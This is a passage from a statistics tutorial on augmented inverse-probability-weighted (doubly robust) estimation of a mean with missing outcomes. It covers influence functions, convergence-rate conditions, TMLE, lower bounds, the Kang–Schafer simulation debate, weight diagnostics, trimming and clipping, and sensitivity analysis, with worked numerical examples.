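The older solution was to limit the complexity of the fitted functions through Donsker conditions. Smooth parametric formulas satisfy these conditions, but Kennedy warns that the conditions may rule out the lasso and random forests. Sample splitting for problems of this type also goes back to the 1970s, although it became popular only with machine learning. In *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects*, Martin, Díaz and Santacatterina (2026) use cross-fitting to avoid such restrictions when they estimate the effect of hormone therapy on coronary heart disease from follow-up data with dropout.

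### The influence function

Step 7 treats the scores as n independent measurements, even though they come from estimated models. The influence function explains when this is legitimate.

The influence function of a population quantity measures how fast the quantity changes when a small share of identical cases joins the population. For an ordinary mean it is Y − μ, because a case pulls the mean towards its own outcome. For a mean with missing outcomes it is the score under the true models, minus μ:

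φ = m(X) + (R/π(X))·(Y − m(X)) − μ.

An observed success of the second kind has a score of 3.4, so φ is 2.8. Adding one such case to the 1,000 should raise the estimate by about 2.8/1,000, and recomputing the estimate directly gives 0.6028. The effect is large because the extra success also raises the prediction for the 400 unobserved cases of that kind. Adding an unobserved case of the same kind lowers the estimate by only 0.0002.

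Kennedy gives a short derivation. Pretend that X takes a limited number of values x, each with population share p(x), so that μ = Σ m(x)·p(x). Influence functions behave like derivatives and obey the product rule, so we need only two pieces:

- The influence function of the share p(x) is 1 − p(x) for a case with context x and −p(x) for any other case.
- The influence function of m(x) is (Y − m(x)) / (π(x)·p(x)) for an observed case with context x and zero for any other case.

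Multiplying the first piece by m(x) and summing gives m(X) − μ. Multiplying the second by p(x) and summing gives the weighted prediction error, (R/π(X))·(Y − m(X)). Their sum is φ, so the AIPW formula follows from routine calculus.

The error of the cross-fitted estimate then splits into three parts:

μ̂ − μ = (average of φ) + (extra noise from estimating the scores) + (remaining bias).

The average of φ is a mean of n independent terms, so in large samples it is approximately normal with standard error SD(φ)/√n. Step 7 estimates this standard error.

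Cross-fitting controls the extra noise by fitting the models for each fold on the other folds. Given those models, the noise in a fold has mean zero, and its standard deviation is at most the typical difference between the estimated and true scores, divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and a typical difference of 0.1, this bound is about 0.001. The noise becomes negligible as the models converge, however slowly.

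Calculus also explains why the remaining bias is the product of the two models' errors, as derived earlier. Prediction alone has a bias proportional to the error in m̂. The influence function measures this first-order effect, and AIPW subtracts an estimate of it. Only second-order terms remain, as in a Taylor series without its linear term. For this mean, these terms multiply an error in one model by an error in the other. For some other quantities, such as the average height of a density curve, the second-order term is the square of a single error, and there is no second model to make it zero.

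### How accurate the two models have to be

The interval in step 7 allows for sampling error but not for the remaining bias, so the bias has to be small compared with the standard error. Suppose n = 10,000 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, which makes the standard error 0.01. If each model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bias can be of order 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, as large as the standard error. With a bias of that size, a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true mean only 83 percent of the time. Using the predictions alone could give a bias of 0.1, ten times the standard error.

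More data helps only if the models improve quickly enough. The standard error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so if both models improve at the same rate, their errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The table below assumes that each model's error is exactly n raised to the stated power.

| Each model's error | Bias ÷ standard error, n = 10,000 | Bias ÷ standard error, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/5) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
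| n^(−1/4) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| n^(−1/3) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At the slowest rate, collecting a hundred times as much data makes the interval less trustworthy, even though the estimate gets closer to the truth.

Only the product of the two errors matters, so a model that converges quickly can compensate for one that converges slowly. If the outcome model's error shrinks like n^(−1/6), the propensity error must shrink faster than n^(−1/3). If the propensities are known, the outcome model can converge arbitrarily slowly. Small propensities make the condition harder to meet in practice. Kennedy's bound on the bias is the product of the two errors divided by the smallest fitted propensity, so a minimum of 0.2 makes the bound five times the product.

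Whether a learner reaches the rate n^(−1/4) depends on the function it has to learn. For smooth functions, the best possible learner reaches it when the number of derivatives is more than half the number of context variables. Kennedy gives the example of a function with five derivatives and 50 variables, for which the best rate is n^(−1/12). An error of n^(−1/12) falls to 0.1 only with about a trillion cases. The lasso can work with many variables if few of them matter. With 10,000 cases and 1,000 candidate variables, the number that matter should be well below about 14, by the usual condition and ignoring constants.

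An analyst can't check these rates in a single dataset. Prediction error on held-out cases helps in choosing between learners, but it includes both the model's error and the natural variation of the outcome, so it doesn't show how far m̂ is from m.

### The lowest attainable variance

When both models are consistent and the product of their errors shrinks fast enough, AIPW is also efficient, meaning that no other estimator can have a lower large-sample variance without further assumptions.

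The argument starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity when the distribution has a known form with one unknown parameter. An analyst who assumes no form faces a problem at least as hard as any such one-parameter version that includes the truth. The hardest version therefore sets the limit, and its bound turns out to be the variance of φ divided by n. For a mean with missing outcomes this is

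(1/n) · { Var(m(X)) + E[ σ²(X)/π(X) ] },

where σ²(X) is the variance of the outcome among cases with context X. Strictly, the bound concerns the worst case among distributions very close to the true one, which excludes estimators that do well at one distribution by doing badly at its neighbours.

In the running example, the two terms in braces are 0.04 and 0.70, which add up to 0.74. If no outcomes were missing, the total would be 0.24, the variance of a single outcome. The 1,000 cases, half of them with observed outcomes, therefore give about as much precision as 324 complete cases. Better learners can't recover the lost precision, because the formula already assumes perfect models.

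Further assumptions can lower the limit, which is why regression prediction with a correct straight line beat AIPW in the Seaman and Vansteelandt example. If one model converges to the wrong function, AIPW generally loses its efficiency.

### Targeted maximum likelihood

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced in 2006, adjusts the outcome model until AIPW's correction is zero, and then simply averages the predictions. For an outcome of 0 or 1, the analyst:

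1. computes m̂(X) and π̂(X) for every case, preferably by cross-fitting;
2. fits a logistic regression of Y to the observed cases, with the log-odds of m̂(X) as a fixed starting point and 1/π̂(X) as the only covariate, without an intercept;
3. uses the fitted coefficient to update the prediction for every case, observed or not; and
4. averages the updated predictions.

The correction is zero for the same reason as in the 1999 covariate form, but here any learner can supply the initial predictions, and the update estimates only one coefficient. The standard error again comes from the standard deviation of the scores, with the updated predictions in place of m̂.

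In the running example, starting from the crude prediction of 0.72 for everyone and using the true propensities gives a coefficient of about −0.17. The updated predictions are about 0.675 for the first kind of case and 0.525 for the second. These are still well away from the true values of 0.8 and 0.4, but their average is exactly 0.60 because the update targets the population mean, not the individual predictions.

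TMLE and AIPW behave the same in large samples when both models are good. Kennedy's main argument for TMLE in smaller samples is that, unlike AIPW, it keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes. TMLE is therefore better when outcomes have firm limits and some weights are large. AIPW is better when the propensities are known and the analyst wants an exactly unbiased estimate, since TMLE loses exact unbiasedness by fitting its coefficient to the same outcomes. AIPW is also easier to compute and explain.

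### A converging estimate with an invalid interval

The double robustness of an estimate does not extend to its confidence interval. Dukes, Vansteelandt and Whitney (2022), in *On doubly robust inference for double machine learning*, distinguish doubly robust consistency from doubly robust inference, which requires the interval to reach its stated coverage in large samples when only one model is consistent. Standard AIPW with flexible learners has doubly robust consistency but typically does not provide doubly robust inference.

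Suppose the outcome model converges to the wrong function, so that its error stays at 0.1, while the propensity error is n^(−1/3). The product still goes to zero, but more slowly than the standard error. If the bias is as large as the product allows and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| Cases | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0100 | 92% |
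| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 83% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 42% |

The interval gets worse even though the estimate improves at every step. The centre is shifted, and the propensity learner's errors now make up a leading part of the estimate's error. The distribution of those errors is often unknown and need not be normal.

The simplest fix is to use parametric formulas for both models. If one of them is correctly specified, the error in its coefficients behaves like a sample average, so the estimate remains approximately normal. The standard deviation of the scores omits the effect of this error, but a bootstrap that refits both models in every resample includes it. However, one formula must be exactly right. For data with many variables, statisticians have developed versions with specially designed lasso-type penalties. These versions require one model to be correct and to involve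 few variables.

A second approach is to estimate the troublesome part of the bias and subtract it. Dukes and colleagues do this for the partially linear model, in which an action changes the mean outcome by the same amount in every context. If the outcome model is wrong, the analyst regresses its prediction errors on the fitted propensity and uses the result to correct the bias. If the propensity model is wrong, the analyst regresses its errors on the fitted outcome. These extra regressions have only one covariate, so they are much easier than the original ones. For a mean with missing outcomes, Mark van der Laan in 2014 and Benkeser and colleagues in 2017 built similar corrections into TMLE. The 2017 version needs three extra regressions.

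van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024), in *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, offer something simpler. After cross-fitting, the analyst recalibrates each model with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from the original predictions to what actually happened. Cases that share a recalibrated prediction then have an average outcome equal to it. The analyst puts the recalibrated models into the usual AIPW formula. Under a further technical condition on how the two models' errors are related, the estimate is approximately normal if one model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), even if the other model is wrong. The usual standard error works if both models are consistent, however slow one of them is. If one may be inconsistent, the analyst needs their bootstrap procedure. In tests on partly simulated datasets, calibration reduced bias and improved coverage.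 It takes only a few lines of code, which makes it the easiest of these repairs to try with flexible learners.

A wrong model can still cause problems. Dukes and colleagues show that when only one model is consistent, their repaired estimator may be non-regular, meaning its large-sample distribution can change sharply with tiny changes in the population. A confidence interval can then be valid for each fixed population as the sample grows but still perform poorly at a given sample size. In simulations with moderate samples, Dukes and colleagues nevertheless found less bias and better coverage.

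### Whether any method can do better

*The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman, 2023) examines whether a better estimator could avoid the product of errors in AIPW. An analyst receives two fitted models from a black box, along with fresh data. The analyst assumes only that the true functions lie within certain distances of the fitted ones, and nothing about their smoothness or how many variables matter. The paper compares estimators by their worst error over all populations that satisfy this assumption.

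They proved that no estimator can improve on n^(−1/2) plus the product of the two fitted functions' errors, except by a constant factor. Their proof covers the average covariance between action and outcome within a context, and the usual doubly robust estimator of that quantity attains the limit. They perturb both fitted functions with many narrow bumps. The covariance depends on whether the bumps in the two functions point the same way, but if the bumps are narrow enough, too few cases fall on any one of them for the data to reveal this.

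Average treatment effects have a different mathematical form, so they needed a new construction, in which the bumps in one function depend on the other. Jin and Syrgkanis (2024) introduced this construction in *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* and obtained the same limit. This limit holds even if the analyst already knows the mean outcome under one of the two actions and has only the other to estimate. In *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*, Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) proved the limit directly for a mean with outcomes missing at random, when the error in the inverse propensities is no larger than the error in the outcome model. In *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the theory to a broad class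 of averages of an unknown function.

Estimators can converge faster under further assumptions. If the analyst knows that the functions are smooth, higher-order estimators can estimate the remaining bias and subtract it. Bonvini and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that certain regressions using the fitted models' predictions as covariates are smooth. The product of the two errors in the limit is then replaced by the square of the smaller error. With errors of 0.05 and 0.30, this lowers it from 0.015 to 0.0025. Their estimator attains the new limit under certain conditions.

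Work since 2025 has looked for gains that don't require smoothness, mostly in the partially linear model. In *It's Hard to Be Normal*, Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025) found that the standard method has the best possible rate if the part of the action that the context does not explain is normally distributed. Other estimators can beat the standard method if this part is independent of the context and not normal. They help with continuous actions such as prices or doses, but not with a yes-or-no action, for which the standard rate is again the best possible.

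Gu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation*, split a learner's error into an approximation error a, which would remain with unlimited data, and a stochastic error s, which comes from the finite sample. Their estimator, unlike the standard one, can use the whole class of functions that the learner searches. When no consistent model of the action is available, the standard method has an error of order a + s on top of the sampling error, and theirs reduces this to a + s². With a = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the figure falls from 0.11 to 0.02.

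Their estimator chooses weights that nearly cancel any difference between two functions the outcome learner could have produced, instead of modeling the action's propensity. The outcome learner should be more flexible than the one that predicts best, because the method removes most of the harm from stochastic error but none from approximation error. They extend the approach to average treatment effects.

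Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, determined the best possible rate when the two models use different learners. Writing the subscripts m and π for the outcome model and the model of the action, the unavoidable error beyond n^(−1/2) is of order

a_m·a_π + min{ a_π·s_m + s_π², a_m·s_π + s_m² },

compared with (a_m + s_m)·(a_π + s_π) for the standard method. If both learners can represent the truth, so that a_m and a_π are zero, this is the smaller of s_m² and s_π² instead of their product s_m·s_π. With stochastic errors of 0.20 and 0.05, the standard figure is 0.01 and the best possible is 0.0025. If the two errors are equal, there is nothing to gain.

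The newer results are compatible with the earlier limits, which apply to an estimator that uses only two fitted functions and bounds on their total errors. An analyst who takes predictions from standard software usually has only this information, and in that case cross-fitted AIPW is a sound default for estimating a mean with missing outcomes. The newer methods are likely to help most when one model is much harder to learn than the other, but the exact limit for two different learners has so far been established only for the partially linear model.

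## When both models are wrong or the weights are extreme

The product formula implies that the bias of AIPW is small when both models are nearly right. But the factor 1 − π/π̂ has no lower limit, and a very small fitted propensity can make it a very large negative number. In the running example, the slightly wrong outcome model predicted 0.75 and 0.50 for the two kinds of case (the true means are 0.8 and 0.4), and the slightly wrong propensity model gave 0.70 and 0.25 (the true propensities are 0.8 and 0.2). AIPW converged to 0.614 with these models. If the second fitted propensity were 0.02 instead of 0.25 and everything else stayed the same, the factor for that kind of case would change from 0.2 to −9.

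The factor for the second kind is now 1 − 0.20/0.02 = −9, which turns a prediction error of +0.10 into one of −0.90. AIPW converges to about 0.15, while the true mean is 0.60 and prediction alone gives 0.625. With a fitted propensity of 0.01, AIPW would converge to −0.35, which is impossible for a proportion.

The outcome model predicts 50 too many successes among the 500 cases of the second kind, so the correction should subtract 50. Each of the 100 observed cases should count as five, but dividing by 0.02 makes each count as 50, so the correction subtracts 500 successes instead.

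An analyst would notice this mistake, because the propensity model predicts 10 responses from the second kind and 100 arrived. With dozens of context variables, the region with tiny fitted propensities may contain a single respondent, which is too few for a useful comparison of predicted and actual response counts. Seaman and Vansteelandt point out that the outcome model is also hardest to check there, since few outcomes were observed. The largest multipliers therefore apply to the errors most likely to go unnoticed.

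### Kang and Schafer's simulation

Kang and Schafer wanted to know what happens when both models are wrong but look reasonable. In their artificial population, four independent standard normal variables z₁ to z₄ determine everything:

Y = 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7(z₂ + z₃ + z₄) + noise with variance 1,

log-odds of observing Y = −z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.25z₃ − 0.1z₄.

An analyst who saw the z's could fit both models correctly with ordinary linear and logistic regression. Instead, the analyst sees four transformed variables:

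- x₁ = exp(z₁/2)
- x₂ = z₂/(1 + exp(z₁)) + 10
- x₃ = (z₁z₃/25 + 0.6)³
- x₄ = (z₂ + z₄ + 20)²

The natural choice is to use the x's in the same two kinds of regression. Both models are then wrong, but the usual checks show few signs of it. In a sample of 200, the outcome regression explained 81 percent of the variance among respondents, and its residuals showed no obvious outliers and little sign of a curve. A standard test of the logistic model found nothing wrong. Each wrong model's linear predictors had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the corresponding correct model.

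Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of each size and estimated the mean of 210. With the wrong models, the errors were:

| Estimator | Root mean squared error, n = 200 | Root mean squared error, n = 1,000 | Median absolute error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression prediction | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting (normalised) | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| AIPW | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

Double robustness held when only one model was wrong. At n = 1,000, the error of AIPW was 1.75 with a wrong outcome model and 1.49 with a wrong propensity model. When both were wrong, AIPW was far worse than either simpler method, and its error grew with the sample size because a larger sample is more likely to contain a respondent with a very small fitted propensity. The 1999 covariate form did even worse, with a root mean squared error of about 230,000.

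The figure of 157.21 is unstable. When Robins and colleagues repeated the simulation, they got a root mean squared error of 84 (a mean squared error of 7,047). In one sample, AIPW estimated the mean as −2,213. They traced the extreme estimates to single cases, one of which had a true inverse propensity of 38.7 and a fitted one of 17,068. The median absolute error is a better guide because a few extreme samples barely affect it. AIPW still came last by that measure.

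Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one". They also explained that Bang and Robins's simulation had looked much more favourable because its fitted propensities stayed between about 0.25 and 0.5, so no case could get a large weight.

### The reply and the reversed simulation

Robins and colleagues objected that the example was unusually kind to regression, whether through luck or "cherry-picking". They made three points.

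The first was that the z's predict the outcome almost perfectly. By the formula above, they leave less than 0.1 percent of its variance unexplained. With a correct outcome model, regression and every doubly robust estimator therefore come very close to the average the analyst would have computed with no outcomes missing. This explains why the methods performed about equally well when the outcome model was correct, but not why regression performed best when that model was wrong.

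They also pointed out that regression is itself doubly robust under the linear model for the inverse propensity described earlier, so it had outperformed only those doubly robust estimators that use a logistic propensity model. This is logically correct, but it does little to help an analyst choose between the usual methods.

The strongest point came from a new experiment in which Robins and colleagues kept the population and the wrong models but swapped which outcomes were observed and which were missing. The table gives the square roots of their mean squared errors at n = 1,000, with both models wrong.

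| Estimator | Original data | Reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| Regression prediction | 1.70 | 5.16 |
| Plain weighting | 204 | 2.54 |
| Normalised weighting | 11.5 | 3.97 |
| AIPW | 84 | 3.40 |
| AIPW with normalised correction | 13.9 | 3.37 |
| Propensity-weighted regression | 3.33 | 3.14 |
| The same, with the propensity as an extra covariate | 2.83 | 2.99 |

Regression went from first to last. Plain weighting, the worst method on the original data, became the best. Since an analyst with real data doesn't know which of the two situations applies, neither ranking is a reason to prefer one method in general. The last two rows seem more useful than the reversal itself, because those two estimators had errors of about 3 in both directions. (Regression was better than that on the original data, and plain weighting was on the reversed data.)

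In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied cherry-picking their example. They had modelled it on a study of dieting and body-mass index in adolescent girls and had fixed its main features in advance, including how well the context predicts the outcome. They had expected the doubly robust methods to perform best. They also complained that Bang and Robins had recommended those methods for routine use without any caution, although Robins had warned about highly variable weights in 2000.

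They attribute regression's success to errors that nearly cancelled. The linear model was clearly wrong for the nonrespondents, predicting too low in the middle of the range and too high at the ends. On average, its predictions were 1.68 too low for nonrespondents and correct for respondents, which gives an overall bias of −0.84 when half the outcomes are missing. The respondents' errors followed a similar pattern, so reweighting them could not reveal much. In the reversed data, the model predicted too high for the unobserved cases across the whole range, so the errors did not cancel.

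Kang and Schafer then showed that the reversed failure was visible in the observed data. They plotted the outcome model's residuals against the log-odds of the fitted propensity and found a clear curve. When they added a flexible function of those log-odds to the outcome regression, its root mean squared error fell from 5.16 to 2.77, lower than that of any doubly robust method Robins and colleagues had tried. They saw the problem in the same plot for Zhiqiang Tan's variant of the simulation, where the linear model explained about 99 percent of the variance among respondents but still extrapolated badly.

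Kang and Schafer showed that two plausible models can pass ordinary checks and still make AIPW much worse than regression alone, which is reason enough not to use AIPW without examining the weights. Robins and colleagues showed that regression's better performance depended on which outcomes happened to be missing, and that the worst failures come from particular formulas rather than from double robustness itself. The simulations don't show how often real data resemble either case.

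### Extreme weights when a model is correct

Large weights can cause trouble even if one or both models are right. For a given sample, the difference between the AIPW estimate and the average of all n outcomes, including the missing ones, is exactly

(1/n) Σ (Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ) − 1)·(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)).

With the true propensities, the first factor averages zero over repeated samples. But when the propensity is 0.01, the factor is −1 for an unobserved case and 99 for an observed one, so it takes many such cases to average out. Until then, any prediction error at the observed cases has a large effect.

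Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, use the corresponding expression for treatment effects to explain their simulations. They drew 10,000 datasets of 500 people, about 40 percent of whom received a treatment with a true effect of 1. Overlap means how far the treated and untreated groups share the same contexts, and when it is poor, many propensities are close to 0 or 1. Trimming here means dropping people with fitted propensities within 0.05 of either limit. The root mean squared errors were:

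| Estimator | Good overlap | Poor overlap | Poor overlap, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW, both models correct | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| AIPW, propensity model wrong | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AIPW, outcome model wrong | 0.14 | 2.11 | 0.19 |
| AIPW, both models wrong | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Prediction, correct model | 0.10 | 0.14 | – |
| Prediction, wrong model | 0.40 | 1.09 | – |

With good overlap, AIPW's behavior matches the theory. With poor overlap, a correct propensity model gives very little protection against a wrong outcome model, and the resulting error of 2.11 is twice the size of the effect. AIPW did better with the wrong propensity model than with the correct one, probably because the wrong model left out part of what determined treatment, so its fitted propensities were less extreme.

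Trimming looks excellent in this simulation except when both models are wrong. In real data, dropping people can change the true average effect, but it could not here because the simulation gave everyone the same treatment effect.

### Checking the weights

An analyst can start by examining the distribution of the weights 1/π̂(X) among the observed cases. Each observed case stands for 1/π̂(X) cases, so the weights should add up to roughly n. In the running example with 1,000 cases, the weights from the true propensities add up to 1,000. The weights from the fitted propensities of 0.70 and 0.02 add up to 5,571, and 90 percent of that comes from 100 people.

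A common summary is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of an observed case. It equals the number of observed cases if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if a single case dominates. With the true propensities it is 320, out of 500 observed cases, and with 0.70 and 0.02 it is 124. If 500 respondents had weights of 2 and one more had a weight of 17,068, like the worst case in the repeated simulation, the effective sample size would be 1.1.

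A low effective sample size is a reason to distrust the estimate, but a high one can occur even when the weights are wrong, because it measures only how concentrated they are. For example, the crude propensity model, which assigns 0.5 to everyone, has the highest possible effective sample size, 500, and leads to an estimate of 0.72. The effective sample size also doesn't take the outcome into account, so it is useful to list the cases with the largest corrections, (Y − m̂)/π̂, and recompute the estimate without them. If removing one or two cases changes the estimate by more than a standard error, that should be reported.

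Kang and Schafer's plot of residuals against fitted propensities is an additional check on the outcome model. A trend at low propensities means that the model predicts poorly for the kind of case whose outcomes are mostly missing, which is where its predictions matter most. The plot can only use observed cases, so it becomes uninformative where there are almost none.

### Comparing several estimates

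Comparing the prediction, weighting and AIPW estimates takes little work and sometimes reveals a problem. With the fitted propensity of 0.02, they converge to 0.625, 2.46 and 0.15, so something is obviously wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since all three came to 0.72 with the two crude models. AIPW and prediction also agree whenever the weighted prediction errors among the observed cases add up to zero, even if the predictions for the missing cases are poor.

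Robins and colleagues suggest extending the comparison to several propensity models and several outcome models. The analyst computes a doubly robust estimate for every pair and arranges the results in a grid. If one of the propensity models is correct, all the estimates that use it should agree apart from sampling error, whichever outcome model they use. The same goes for a correct outcome model. An analyst might therefore favour the propensity model whose estimates agree best with one another, and choose the outcome model in the same way.

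They point out that this rule can easily select a wrong model, because noisy estimates may look consistent with each other when there is too little data. The grid is more useful for reporting uncertainty. If reasonable pairs of models give estimates anywhere from 0.55 to 0.70, reporting a single estimate with a standard error of 0.03 would understate the analyst's uncertainty.

### Remedies and what they cost

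Most remedies limit how much a single weight can affect the estimate. The table shows the results of applying some of them to the running example in a large sample, with fitted propensities of 0.70 and 0.02.

| Method | Estimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AIPW | 0.15 | – |
| Normalised correction | 0.54 | Exact unbiasedness with known propensities |
| Clipping at 0.10 | 0.55 | Some bias where the true propensity is below the limit |
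| Prediction alone below 0.10 | 0.65 | Protection from a wrong outcome model there |
| Trimming below 0.10 | 0.81 | The original target |

Normalising means dividing the sum of the weighted prediction errors by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The correction is then a weighted average of the prediction errors, so it can't be larger than the largest of them, and the estimator remains doubly robust. Normalising is an easy improvement, but the root mean squared error in the original simulation was still 13.9, because one case can dominate a weighted average too.

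Propensity-weighted regression, which fits the outcome model with weights 1/π̂(X), did much better there. Marshall Joffe had asked Robins and colleagues years earlier whether this estimator had any advantages. They said probably not, so he never published it, and they later called this bad advice. The estimator remains stable because it uses the weights only to choose the regression's coefficients. The 1999 covariate form lacks this stability because it adds 1/π̂ as a covariate. In a typical sample from the simulation, the largest value of that covariate was 80 among respondents and 1,800 among nonrespondents.

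In weighted regression, a respondent with an enormous weight can pull the fitted line almost through their own outcome, which is harmful if outcomes are noisy and the model is wrong. A stable estimate can also be too biased for its confidence interval to be valid. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, the bias of weighted regression was about twice its standard deviation, so a nominal 95 percent interval with a correct standard error would have contained the true mean only about 47 percent of the time.

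A bounded estimator always stays within the range of possible outcomes. One way to build one is to average predictions that cannot fall outside that range, such as those from a logistic regression fitted with the weights or from the logistic version of TMLE. Another is to adjust the propensity model until the weighted average of the predictions among observed cases equals their plain average among all cases. The normalised weighted average of the outcomes is then doubly robust and lies between the smallest and largest observed outcomes.

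Bounding the estimate again means giving up exact unbiasedness, and the result can still be badly wrong. Robins and colleagues think the trade is worthwhile when weights vary a great deal, and write that "boundedness" then "trumps unbiasedness". This is persuasive for a single study, but less so if many estimates will later be averaged, because averaging reduces noise but not a shared bias.

Other estimators choose the models' coefficients differently. Seaman and Vansteelandt describe a "bias-reduced" method, developed by Vermeulen and Vansteelandt, that fits both models to minimise the squared bias when both are wrong. The remaining bias is then the average of (m̂ − m)·(1 − π), which involves no division by a fitted propensity. Such methods did better than standard AIPW in simulations with a wrong outcome model. But Seaman and Vansteelandt warn that they do not solve the problem when the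 true weights vary widely, because the data then contain little information about a large part of the population.

### Trimming and clipping

Trimming discards cases whose fitted propensities fall below a threshold. In the running example it removes the second kind entirely, so the estimate of 0.81 is close to the first kind's true mean of 0.80 but does not estimate the mean of the whole population. Kang and Schafer also object that the discarded respondents are the ones who most resemble the nonrespondents, and so are the most informative about the missing outcomes. Yang and colleagues nevertheless recommend changing the target when overlap is poor, either by trimming or by overlap weighting, which gives most weight to people who could plausibly have received either treatment. This is reasonable if the people who remain are a group of interest and the analyst describes them.

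Clipping keeps every case and raises any fitted propensity below a threshold to that threshold. This leaves the target unchanged but introduces some bias. Suppose a group has a true propensity of 0.02 and the analyst clips at 0.10. The correction then removes only a fifth of the outcome model's error in that group, so an error of 0.05 falls to 0.04. Plain weighting with the same threshold would shrink the group's contribution to the estimate by four fifths, so clipping biases AIPW much less if the predictions are good.

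Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, builds a procedure on this difference. The threshold falls towards zero as the sample grows, and the analyst can set it from the fitted propensities and treatment indicators before looking at outcomes. Dorn proves that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can then reach 95 percent coverage in large samples even when the propensities are so small that unclipped AIPW has infinite variance. The conditions are demanding, because weaker overlap requires more accurate models. In simulations with very weak overlap, 95 percent intervals covered the true mean 93.5 percent of the time with 10,000 cases and 95.3 percent with 100,000.

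Dorn applies the method to data on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring seriously ill patients. A popular rule drops everyone with a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9, which removes 18 percent of this sample. With trimming, the estimated increase in mortality from the procedure is 5.8 percentage points (standard error 1.7). With clipping, which keeps all patients, it is 6.1 points (standard error 1.8). The implied effect among the discarded patients is 7.4 points, so trimming made little difference here, but finding that out required estimating the effect for everyone.

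In another *Comment* on the simulation, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) suggest a hybrid that uses AIPW where the fitted propensity is above a threshold and prediction alone below it. This keeps the original target and avoids the large weights. It also makes explicit that the estimate relies on extrapolation for part of the population.

### An unrecorded cause

None of these remedies helps if something outside the recorded context affects both the outcome and the chance of observing it. Suppose the second kind of case in the running example consists of two equal groups that the records do not distinguish. One has a mean outcome of 0.6 and a propensity of 0.3, and the other has a mean of 0.2 and a propensity of 0.1. Together they still have a mean of 0.4 and a propensity of 0.2.

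| Second kind of case | Cases | Observed | Successes observed | Successes among the missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden group | 250 | 75 | 45 | 105 |
| Second hidden group | 250 | 25 | 5 | 45 |
| Both | 500 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The success rate is 0.5 among the observed cases and 0.375 among the missing ones. An outcome model that fits the observed data perfectly predicts 0.5, and a perfect propensity model gives a 0.2 probability of being observed. Prediction, weighting and AIPW therefore all estimate the overall mean as (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, but the true mean is 0.60.

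No other choice of models based on the recorded context can do better, except by luck. The observed data would look the same if there were no hidden groups and the second kind had a mean of 0.5, in which case 0.65 would be correct. A method that uses only these data must give the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one. More data, more flexible learners and closer agreement between the estimates don't change this.

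### Reporting the doubt

A sensitivity analysis replaces the missing-at-random assumption with a range of alternatives and reports the estimate under each. Scharfstein, Nabi and colleagues (2021), in *Semiparametric Sensitivity Analysis*, do this by "tilting" the distribution of the observed outcomes. Within each context, they assume that

(distribution of Y among the missing) ∝ (distribution of Y among the observed) × exp{γ·s(Y)}.

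The analyst chooses the function s and varies the number γ. Setting γ to zero amounts to assuming that outcomes are missing at random. If outcomes are 0 or 1 and s(Y) = Y, the odds that Y = 1 among missing cases are e^γ times the odds among observed cases with the same context. The observed data fit every value of γ equally well, so the analyst cannot use them to choose it.

In the example with hidden groups, the results are:

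| Odds among the missing, relative to the observed | Estimated mean |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.57 |
| 1 (missing at random) | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.78 |

Someone who knows the subject can use the table to discuss how much the missing cases might plausibly differ from similar observed cases. For example, the claim that the mean exceeds 0.60 holds only if the odds of success among the missing cases are at least about 0.65 times those among similar observed cases. In the hidden groups, the true ratio was 1 for the first kind of case and 0.6 for the second. Each row also has sampling error, so a full report gives a confidence interval for every value of γ.

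Scharfstein and colleagues derive the influence function for each fixed γ and use it with cross-fitting, as in ordinary AIPW. By their bias formula, when γ is not zero, a correct model of the outcome's distribution still removes the bias, but a correct propensity model alone generally no longer does.

The method was applied to 4,996 births in Pennsylvania to estimate the effect of smoking during pregnancy on birth weight. Smokers' babies were 278 grams lighter on average. Adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, education and alcohol use reduced the difference to 223 grams, with a 95 percent interval from 172 to 274. The records did not include nutrition, genetics or the use of other drugs.

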